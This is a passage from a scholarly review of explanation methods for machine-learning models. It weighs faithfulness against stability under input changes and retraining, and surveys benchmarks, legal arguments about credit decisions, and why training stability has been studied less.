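Dembinsky and colleagues go further and leave agreement between models out of their seven criteria for a good explanation. Several earlier frameworks had included it. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the assumption behind it, that different models should all reason in the same way, and cite work in which two models behaved identically but had radically different inner workings. Their "consistency" criterion only asks a method to return the same result when someone runs it twice on the same model and input. (Their separate "continuity" criterion does mention changes to the model as well as to the input, which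 is hard to square with this.)

For the two thermometer models, Dembinsky and colleagues are clearly right. The explanations (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both correct, and once a company has chosen model A, only (2, 0) is acceptable. But the arbitrariness remains, because the earlier choice of model was arbitrary. On a compatible input, changing the seed would leave the decision the same but might change the reason for it. A person who receives both can't tell that the decision is much more stable than the reason.

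Rewarding explanation methods for agreement would still be the wrong fix, because a method that ignores the model would score best. Dembinsky and colleagues put faithfulness first because without it an explanation "can be completely arbitrary". Bogaert and colleagues object that an explanation picked from many equally good ones is arbitrary too. Both groups want to avoid arbitrary explanations, but they disagree about what an explanation is supposed to describe.

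### Evidence about the world

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, blames much of this disagreement on researchers who don't say what they are explaining. An explanation could describe how a model behaves near one input, how it turns inputs into outputs in general, how someone could change an input to get a different outcome, or how the model captures real patterns in the world. Hancox-Li uses "robustness" to mean that several partly independent routes lead to the same explanation, and argues that it matters to the extent that we care about real patterns.

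The argument comes from the philosophy of science. A result that follows from several different sets of assumptions doesn't depend on the assumptions that differ, and a result that survives small changes in the data is less likely to come from a measurement error. There is also an argument from probability that agreement between mediocre methods can be better evidence than one careful method. If a method has four steps and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 19%. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.8%.

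Models that differ only in their seeds are far from independent, though, because they share their training data, their architecture and often their pre-trained weights. If there is a 10% chance that the data contain a misleading pattern that every model would learn, agreement among a hundred models leaves that chance at 10%. Hancox-Li leaves open how far equally good models count as independent. Agreement across seeds rules out little besides luck in training. Agreement across different types of model and fresh data would be much stronger evidence, but it is harder to get, as Thackshanaramana's comparison of tree-based and linear models showed.

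Disagreement between good models is easier to interpret, because it shows that the data don't determine which feature matters. Hancox-Li's example is a set of good models of reoffending, built from the data behind the COMPAS algorithm. Race was less important in the models where criminal history was more important. A researcher who published one model with a low score for race could be right about that model but wrong to conclude that race is unimportant in the data.

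Even a developer who only wants accurate predictions may need stable explanations, depending on the task. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested that unstable explanations may be good enough for debugging, and Hancox-Li disagrees, but each seems right about a different task. A faithful explanation is enough to check what the current model computes, but deciding what to change in the next version requires a pattern that will persist after retraining. For example, a developer who learns that model A relies on x₁ might buy a better thermometer for x₁, then retrain and get model B, which ignores x₁.

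A company that retrains its model every month may want to describe its training procedure, which is a narrower aim than describing the world. Each model is then only one sample of what the procedure produces. A faithful description of the procedure has to cover what it usually produces and how much the results vary, and a second batch of training runs should lead to roughly the same description. Training stability is therefore part of faithfulness for a procedure, but it applies to the summary of many runs and not to each model's explanation.

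### The refused applicant

Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which they say typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half.

They connect this with two laws. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States, they point out, the lender's notice to the applicant would change only because of randomness in training. But that doesn't make the notice false. Lenders have to list the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and if the deployed model refused this applicant because of income, income is the principal reason. On a plain reading, the law requires the reasons to be faithful to the decision. An explanation averaged over 25 models that were never used could be perfectly stable and still fail that requirement.

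Caraker and colleagues also cite Article 13(3)(b)(ii) of the European Union's AI Act, which they say requires providers to disclose "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They count unstable explanations among those circumstances. If they are right, a provider would have to disclose the instability, which is a much lighter duty than removing it. Both points are the researchers' interpretations, not rulings by a court or regulator, so they don't establish that either law requires explanations to stay the same after retraining.

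The practical case for stability is stronger than the legal one. Mishra and colleagues discuss applicants who want to know how they could change the outcome. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's salary and x₂ is the money paid into their account at the bank each month. The two are equal for nearly everyone. The bank's current model computes 2x₁ and approves scores of at least 3. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 2, learns that salary was the reason, and takes a second job that pays into an account at another bank. The applicant is now at (1.5, 1) and would score 3 under the old model. But the bank has since retrained, and its new model computes 2x₂, so the score is still 2.

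The original explanation was completely faithful, but it still led the applicant to waste a lot of effort. The two models were interchangeable only for people whose salary and deposits rise together, and the explanation led the applicant to raise one without the other. The average explanation, (1, 1), would have given the applicant reason to raise both, and an applicant at (1.5, 1.5) passes under either model. Advice about a future application is about the bank's future models, so it needs training stability. The bank could also protect the applicant without changing the explanation, by judging the second application with the old model.

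People who receive a reason for a refusal also tend to take it as a justification. Hancox-Li thinks it is acceptable to explain only the model in use to an experienced data scientist, but that giving a layperson one reason, with no hint that a hundred equally good models might have produced others, is a form of "miseducation". That is a reason to disclose the alternatives, though doing so may not reassure anyone. Hancox-Li cites a study in which participants could explore several explanations with a special tool, and most of them didn't trust it.

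Hancox-Li also sees a moral hazard, because an organisation with many equally accurate models can deploy the one with the most acceptable explanation, for example one that gives race and gender low scores. A survey about a model for bail decisions suggests this would work. Participants found explanations much more acceptable when they left out factors such as race and gender, although every explanation described the same model about equally well.

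That experiment involves choosing between explanations of one model, which is plainly deceptive. Choosing between models is less clear-cut, because the chosen model may really make less use of race. Rudin similarly sees an advantage in having many good models, because an expert can add constraints without losing accuracy. But other features can stand in for race, so readers may infer too much from a low score for race. A rule that explanations must be stable wouldn't prevent any of this. Requiring the organisation to show how the scores vary across its good models would at least reveal that it had a choice.

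Auditors have a related problem. Caraker and colleagues argue that SHAP can't reliably show whether a model discriminates through a proxy such as postcode, because when features are correlated, the result can flip between models trained with different seeds. An auditor examining one deployed model can accept this, since the models may really differ, but the finding then applies only until the company retrains the model.

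### Small changes to the input

Explanations may differ between models because the models reason differently, but that defence doesn't apply when only the input changes. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore keep input stability as a criterion. Without it, they say, explanations may change "without reasons rooted in the model's behavior". Sometimes there is such a reason, as with max(x₁, x₂), where a small change in the input can change which feature determines the output. An explanation should be about as stable as the model's use of its features, because requiring more stability would make it inaccurate.

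Hancox-Li gives three reasons to worry about an explanation that changes when the input barely does. One is that we expect a model to treat neighbouring inputs similarly, and another is that similar events in the world usually have similar explanations. Neither expectation always holds. A network of ReLU units can switch features abruptly, and some real processes, such as the freezing of water, have thresholds.

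The remaining reason to require stability, limited precision in measurement, applies even when explanations are perfectly faithful. Suppose a bank estimates an applicant's monthly spending at $2,000, give or take $50, and the main reason for refusal is income when spending is below $2,010 and debt when it is above. Each explanation is right for its own input, but nobody knows the applicant's exact spending, so the bank shouldn't report either reason as a fact about this person. Stability adds something here that faithfulness doesn't cover, because faithfulness only concerns the numbers that went into the model.

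What we should ask for therefore depends on both the subject of the explanation and the kind of change:

| Subject of the explanation | Small change to the input | New training seed |
|---|---|---|
| One deployed model | Scores should change only as far as the model's use of the features does | Scores may change freely, because the model is different |
| A training procedure | The same, for the typical model it produces | A summary of many runs should stay the same |
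| The world | Scores should hold within measurement error, unless there is a real threshold | Scores should hold, and also for other model types and new data |

Subhash and colleagues recommend a similar approach in general. If we know which properties a use requires, we can test methods for these properties by computer and discard unsuitable ones before running studies with people.

### Instability as a sign of unfaithfulness

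The view that stability is part of faithfulness rests on two assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature. The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, which would make training stability a test of faithfulness. The "prediction assumption" is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, which would make input stability a test too.

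The thermometer models are a counterexample to the first claim and max(x₁, x₂) to the second, so neither holds universally. But dismissing stability tests for this reason alone would be unfair, because deletion tests also depend on an assumption. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, they assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is false for any model that needs only one of two words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes all tests of faithfulness as proxies that rely on different assumptions, and calls their validation an open problem.

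It is more plausible that, if the assumptions hold often enough, instability is evidence of unfaithfulness but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a faithful explanation would change anyway. Suppose we think a method has a 50% chance of being faithful. After retraining, a faithful method would change its top feature 30% of the time, because the models really differ, and an unfaithful one would do so 60% of the time. If we retrain once and the top feature changes, the chance that the method is faithful falls to 0.15/0.45, or 33%. If a faithful method would also change its top feature 60% of the time, we learn nothing. The two rates could easily be close when features are strongly correlated. A change is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness when the models share nearly all their weights, as the frozen versions of CamemBERT do.

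Some researchers still use the strong version. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, counts it as a flaw if an explanation method gives different scores to a model and its smaller, distilled version. But the smaller model may well have to compute the same answers in a different way, in which case a faithful method should give it different scores.

A tester can often find out whether a change in the explanation is justified by swapping explanations. Given two retrained models, the tester runs a deletion test on each model with both its own explanation and the other's. For the thermometer models, each explanation works only for its own model, so the difference between the explanations reflects a real difference between the models. If both explanations had worked equally well on both models, the likely causes would be noise in the method or two features that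 can replace each other. The same check works for two neighbouring inputs. It has all the weaknesses of deletion tests, but it distinguishes a real difference from these other causes, which a stability score can't do.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) present the most recent case for linking the two properties. They discuss interpretation methods in general, including those that examine individual neurons. They argue that many different interpretations can fit the same behaviour, and that robust ones should help to uncover faithful ones because some themes should recur across them.

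Their example shows how limited that help can be. In a toy data set for translating English into Spanish, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that triggers the masculine form "el" could be detecting doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or detecting men, which would not. Both interpretations are reproducible. To decide between them, a researcher has to test a sentence unlike the training data, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor. Lee and colleagues therefore call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient. Calling it necessary is too strong for separately trained models, since they also say that two models can behave identically through radically different mechanisms. The requirement is much more reasonable for repeated analyses of the same model.

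As evidence, Lee and colleagues cite *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021), which proposed stability as a notion of faithfulness to complement tests that remove words. Yin and colleagues used techniques from research on adversarial attacks to design new explanation methods. These did well on the new criteria and also overcame some weaknesses of gradient methods on the removal tests, which suggests that the two goals are compatible. But Yin and colleagues also found that conclusions about how faithful an explanation is could vary substantially with the notion of faithfulness used. This suggests that stability tests and removal tests measure different properties.

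*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) attacks a text classifier with altered inputs and, unlike a stability test, requires the explanation to change along with the model's reasoning. This doesn't contradict input stability, which applies only when the prediction stays the same. An explanation that never changes would fail this test, so using the test alongside a stability test makes sense.

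### Whether the stable methods are also the faithful ones

If stability were a good sign of faithfulness, methods that do well on one would usually do well on the other. The largest comparison of this kind is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues published in 2024 in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They ranked up to 17 explanation methods with 11 measures of faithfulness and six of input stability, using three data sets and three model architectures for each of three kinds of data: two-dimensional images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space).

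The table gives the average ranks of five methods, out of 17 for images and 14 for point clouds, where 1 is best. Expected Gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and LRP attention combines layer-wise relevance propagation with a model's attention weights.

| Method | Faithfulness, images | Stability, images | Faithfulness, point clouds | Stability, point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
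| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 14.5 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| LRP attention | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 2.8 |

On images, LIME ranked near the bottom for both faithfulness and stability, and Expected Gradients ranked near the top for both. On point clouds, LIME had the best average rank for faithfulness and the worst for stability, while LRP attention was the most stable method and the second least faithful. If we correlate the methods' average ranks on the two criteria, we get about 0.42 for images, 0.16 for medical scans and −0.70 for point clouds. So a developer who chose the most stable method, hoping it was also the most faithful, would do fairly well with images and badly with point clouds.

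The measures behind these averages often disagree. On point clouds, four of the 11 faithfulness measures rank LRP attention in the top three and the other seven rank it tenth or lower, so the correlation of −0.70 depends partly on which measures Klein and colleagues included. For images, they tested whether the measures of one criterion agreed on a method's rank better than random rankings would. On average, the faithfulness measures did so in only 44% of cases and the stability measures in 40%. Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation on images may be stronger than 0.42, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a strongly negative correlation.

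Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice, saying it consistently ranks near the top for both faithfulness and stability. That fairly describes their results for images, but on point clouds its average rank for faithfulness was slightly below the middle. They also added SmoothGrad and VarGrad to the existing methods and found no substantial improvement in faithfulness or stability, which conflicts with the gains Yeh and colleagues reported from smoothing.

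Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's newer benchmark measures only stability, so it doesn't help here. LATEC doesn't test training stability, because it never retrains a model with a new seed to see whether the explanations change. The much smaller comparison by Zafar and colleagues does, and in it the least stable method, integrated gradients, was not the least faithful.

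## Why faithfulness has been studied more

Researchers have studied faithfulness more than input stability, and input stability far more than training stability. These two gaps may have different causes.

### How large the gaps are

Nauta and colleagues recorded the tests used in 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduce, apply or evaluate a method for explaining models. Researchers deleted features in 40 of these papers. In 31 they deleted features one after another, and in 10 they deleted single features, with one paper doing both. Nineteen papers tested whether explanations survive slight changes to the input. Two tested implementation invariance, but only one, by Tseng and colleagues, compared importance scores across random initialisations of the model. The other varied the reference input of a SHAP-based method.

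Dembinsky and colleagues counted sources that proposed measures, rather than sources that used them. They collected 362, up to January 2025, that introduced a new measure or a variant of an old one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen groups are meant to measure fidelity, their word for faithfulness, directly, and three more are meant to do so partly. Only two are meant to measure consistency, which here means getting the same result from repeated runs on one model. The group that contains the deletion tests has 75 references, compared with 19 for the main group on input stability.

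DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky works, hosts an online version with more detail. One group of tests uses several models trained on the same data to check an explanation. It has four references, and researchers directly compared different models' explanations of the same input in only one of them. Another group, "setup consistency", has 11 references. DFKI describes it as explaining the same input and model several times, so it doesn't appear to be a retraining test, although the name sounds like one.

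| Test | Papers using it, 2014–2020 | Sources proposing it, up to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an expected explanation | 62 | 119 |
| Deleting features the explanation ranks highly | 40 | 75 |
| Changing the input slightly | 19 | 19 |
| Comparing explanations of separately trained models | 1 | 1, in a group of 4 |

The columns don't match exactly. The 119 sources include tests on artificial data with a known answer, which Nauta and colleagues count separately. The first 19 also includes papers about other kinds of explanation, such as decision rules.

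Both reviews probably undercount retraining tests. Nauta and colleagues searched twelve conferences for titles containing forms of "explain" or "interpret", which would have missed *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that proposed implementation invariance. They also skipped appendices, where a check across a few seeds could easily appear. Dembinsky and colleagues found most of their sources by following references backwards from earlier work, a method that can easily miss a small literature that few others cite. Their group of four leaves out the studies by Fel, Zafar and Watson and their colleagues, who had all compared separately trained models by 2022. But even with ten more studies, training stability would still have been studied far less than faithfulness.

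In the 312 papers that introduced a new method, Nauta and colleagues found that researchers tested faithfulness, which they call correctness, less often than agreement with prior knowledge or whether the explanation was enough to account for the output. The lead over correctness was small. If we count each paper once, their tables list 68 papers that compared explanations with an expectation or with another method's explanations, and 64 that tested correctness in any of six ways. A third of the 312 papers offered only examples as evidence. Of all 361 papers, only three used both a deletion test and the test of slight changes.

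### What the toolkits measure

Many researchers don't write their own tests, so the choice of tests in standard software influences what they study. Quantus, a widely used toolkit, has 27 measures in six families: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic tests. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) calls these the most established categories of explanation quality. But the robustness family in Quantus covers only whether explanations stay stable when the input changes. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) lists three measures from that family, all of which change the input: the local Lipschitz estimate, maximum sensitivity and average sensitivity.

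Randomisation tests do change the model, but for the opposite purpose. They test faithfulness by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and a good explanation is supposed to change as a result.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a second toolkit, with eight measures of faithfulness and three of input stability. It comes with 16 trained models, one neural network and one logistic regression for each of its eight data sets. A user can therefore run all 11 measures without training anything, but has no second copy of a network to compare with the first. Agarwal and colleagues also describe an older benchmark for variants of SHAP, which measures faithfulness but not stability.

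These categories shape later reviews. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several kinds of data, sorts evaluations into the six Quantus families, none of which obviously fits a retraining test.

### Why faithfulness is ahead of input stability

The most openly stated reason is that faithfulness matters more. Bogaert and colleagues write that faithfulness and plausibility are the criteria most often cited as fundamental, and Loncour and colleagues say the two "usually come first". The counts fit this fairly well, since agreement with expectations was one of the two properties researchers tested most, and correctness came next.

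Dembinsky and colleagues treat the large number of fidelity measures as evidence that fidelity is fundamental. This argument is weak, because researchers may propose many measures when none of the existing ones works well. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves say the variety shows that no measure of fidelity is universally accepted.

This points to a second cause, which is my inference and not these authors' claim. Deletion tests have well-known flaws, including problems with unfamiliar inputs and redundant features, and each flaw has prompted papers proposing a repair. If these repairs help explain why faithfulness has been studied more, its lead should be bigger in proposals than in use, and it is. Deletion leads input stability by about two to one in Nauta and colleagues' count of uses, and by about four to one in Dembinsky and colleagues' count of proposals. The first ratio rises to almost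 three to one if we add 15 papers in which researchers removed or kept all the important features at once. The reviews cover different years and venues, so this is only weak support. Measures of input stability have also needed repairs, so flaws can explain only part of the lead.

A third possible cause is that a stability test isn't enough on its own, because an explanation that never changes will pass it. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves this for a method that returns the same randomly chosen list of scores for every input and every model. The method fails only the paper's requirement about redundant features, because two copies of the same feature will generally get different scores.

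A researcher with room for only one test would therefore be wise to choose faithfulness, though nobody in these sources gives this as their reason for neglecting stability. Nauta and colleagues found 73 papers that introduced a method and measured exactly one property of its explanations.

Differences in computation explain little of this first gap. Deleting 50 features one after another requires running the model 51 times. Testing a gradient explanation on 50 altered inputs requires computing 51 gradients, which takes longer but still needs little computation. The difference is larger for LIME and SHAP, because each new explanation requires many runs of the model.

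### Why training stability is last

Researchers test input stability much more often than training stability. Giving priority to faithfulness can't explain this difference, because neither is a test of faithfulness. The argument about constant explanations can't explain it either, because a constant explanation passes both kinds of stability test.

The most obvious possible reason is that testing robustness can take much more computation. A deletion test needs one trained model, while the UCLouvain protocol starts with 200 training runs. Vascotto and colleagues call robustness "often overlooked", but they design a measure only for changes to the input, partly so that practitioners can use it without retraining. Afifi compared explanations across four seeds for delivery problems with 50 customers, but used only one seed per version when checking problems with 100. Afifi acknowledges this limit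 without explaining it, but the reason is probably the computation needed to train larger models.

But researchers have been willing to retrain models to measure faithfulness. Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain experiments took 1,350 training runs. Dembinsky and colleagues list ten references for faithfulness tests that involve retraining and four for tests that check explanations across models.

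A small test of training stability also takes much less computation than the full protocol. Zafar and colleagues needed only two copies of each classifier. Bogaert and colleagues mention another early study that used just two seeds, without checking that the models were equally accurate or agreed on the prediction. Two seeds are enough to reveal a problem, though not to show how explanations are distributed. The computation required therefore explains why studies with 100 models are rare, but not why so few researchers trained even a second model.

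Limited access to models is a related cause, also inferred. An auditor or customer usually has a single model and lacks the training data needed to produce another. Dembinsky and colleagues advise that tests that alter the model suit researchers better than practitioners with a fixed system. This may explain why companies and auditors rarely test training stability. It doesn't explain the counts above, because most of those papers come from researchers who invent explanation methods and can train additional models.

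The counts seem to fit best with the view that differences between explanations after retraining come from the model, and so reveal little about the explanation method. DFKI notes that different models may learn "distinct (yet valid) rationales", so neither high nor low agreement necessarily reflects the quality of an explanation. Such a result is of little use to someone trying to show that their new explanation method works, whereas a remove-and-retrain score at least ranks the method against its competitors. When only the input changes, a different explanation is harder to attribute to the model, although a model can abruptly switch which features it uses.

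That view can't fully explain why faithfulness has been studied more, because not everyone shares it. Dembinsky and colleagues cite several frameworks, the oldest from 2018, that list agreement between models as a desirable property, but hardly anyone measured it. Part of the difficulty may be how some authors state the requirement. Nauta and colleagues cite a version in which models trained from different seeds should get the same explanation if they follow the same reasoning path. A tester can't directly check whether they do, so a failed test could mean either that the explanations are at fault or that the models reason differently.

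The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (ICML 2026) disputes the idea that the model alone determines how stable its explanations are. It compares three image classifiers that all performed almost perfectly on chest X-rays. With LayerCAM, a heatmap method, InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations. With Grad-CAM++, a similar method, DenseNet201 came first and InceptionV3's score was 17.3% lower. If the most stable model depends on the explanation method, a stability score reflects both the model and the method.

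Ordinary research habits may also hide the problem. Bogaert and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish the random seed so that others can reproduce their results, but rarely vary it. Anyone who repeats the work with the published seed should get the same model and, with a deterministic explanation method, the same explanation. The explanation then looks reproducible, although a different seed might have changed it.

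Inconsistent vocabulary makes these problems worse. Faithfulness has several names too, but a researcher who searches for tests of "consistency" may find tests that use repeated runs on one model, while one who searches for "robustness" may find only tests that change the input. Dembinsky and colleagues say relevant papers are hard to find by keyword because the field lacks a shared vocabulary. Of their 362 sources, six came directly from the database search and 317 from following references, though this contrast exaggerates the problem because they designed the search mainly to find other reviews. Even so, researchers are likely to reinvent or leave out tests they can't find by name.

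I think the dispute over blame and the cost of training together explain most of this second gap. The cost discourages researchers from running large studies, and they have less reason to run small ones when they doubt what the result would mean.

### Whether the gap is closing

Studies of training stability have become more common and more careful since 2025. Besides the UCLouvain experiments and the work of Caraker and colleagues, they now include research on particular applications. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis, examined models for four online courses. For 100 students per course, it derived importance scores from counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the input that would alter the prediction. It compared the scores across five model seeds, and then across five seeds for the explanation method with the model fixed.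 The scores varied widely between models but much less between runs of the explanation method, and for two courses they hardly varied between those runs.

Afifi included a deletion test and a cross-seed test in the same evaluation, which almost nobody had done before 2021. Stability still has a separate table, because each row of Afifi's main scorecard describes one trained model. General arguments for stability are also more common now. Lee and colleagues want interpretations to be robust before anyone relies on them to evaluate a model, and the ICML position paper calls for mandatory checks across several explanation methods.

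It is harder to say whether training stability is catching up with faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues' search ended in January 2025, so their counts don't cover later work, and research on faithfulness has continued. In July 2026, Afifi still described stability as the criterion "most easily asserted and least often measured". Some of the new attention to stability has gone to input stability, as in the benchmark by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar. The framework Dembinsky and colleagues published in 2026 deliberately leaves out agreement between models, so researchers who choose their tests from it have little reason to retrain models.

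Toolkits could include several copies of each model, trained with different random seeds. With five seeds per model, OpenXAI would need 80 trained models instead of 16, but most of its data sets are small tables on which training is quick. Researchers could then test training stability as easily as they now run a deletion test, although they would still disagree about what a low score means.
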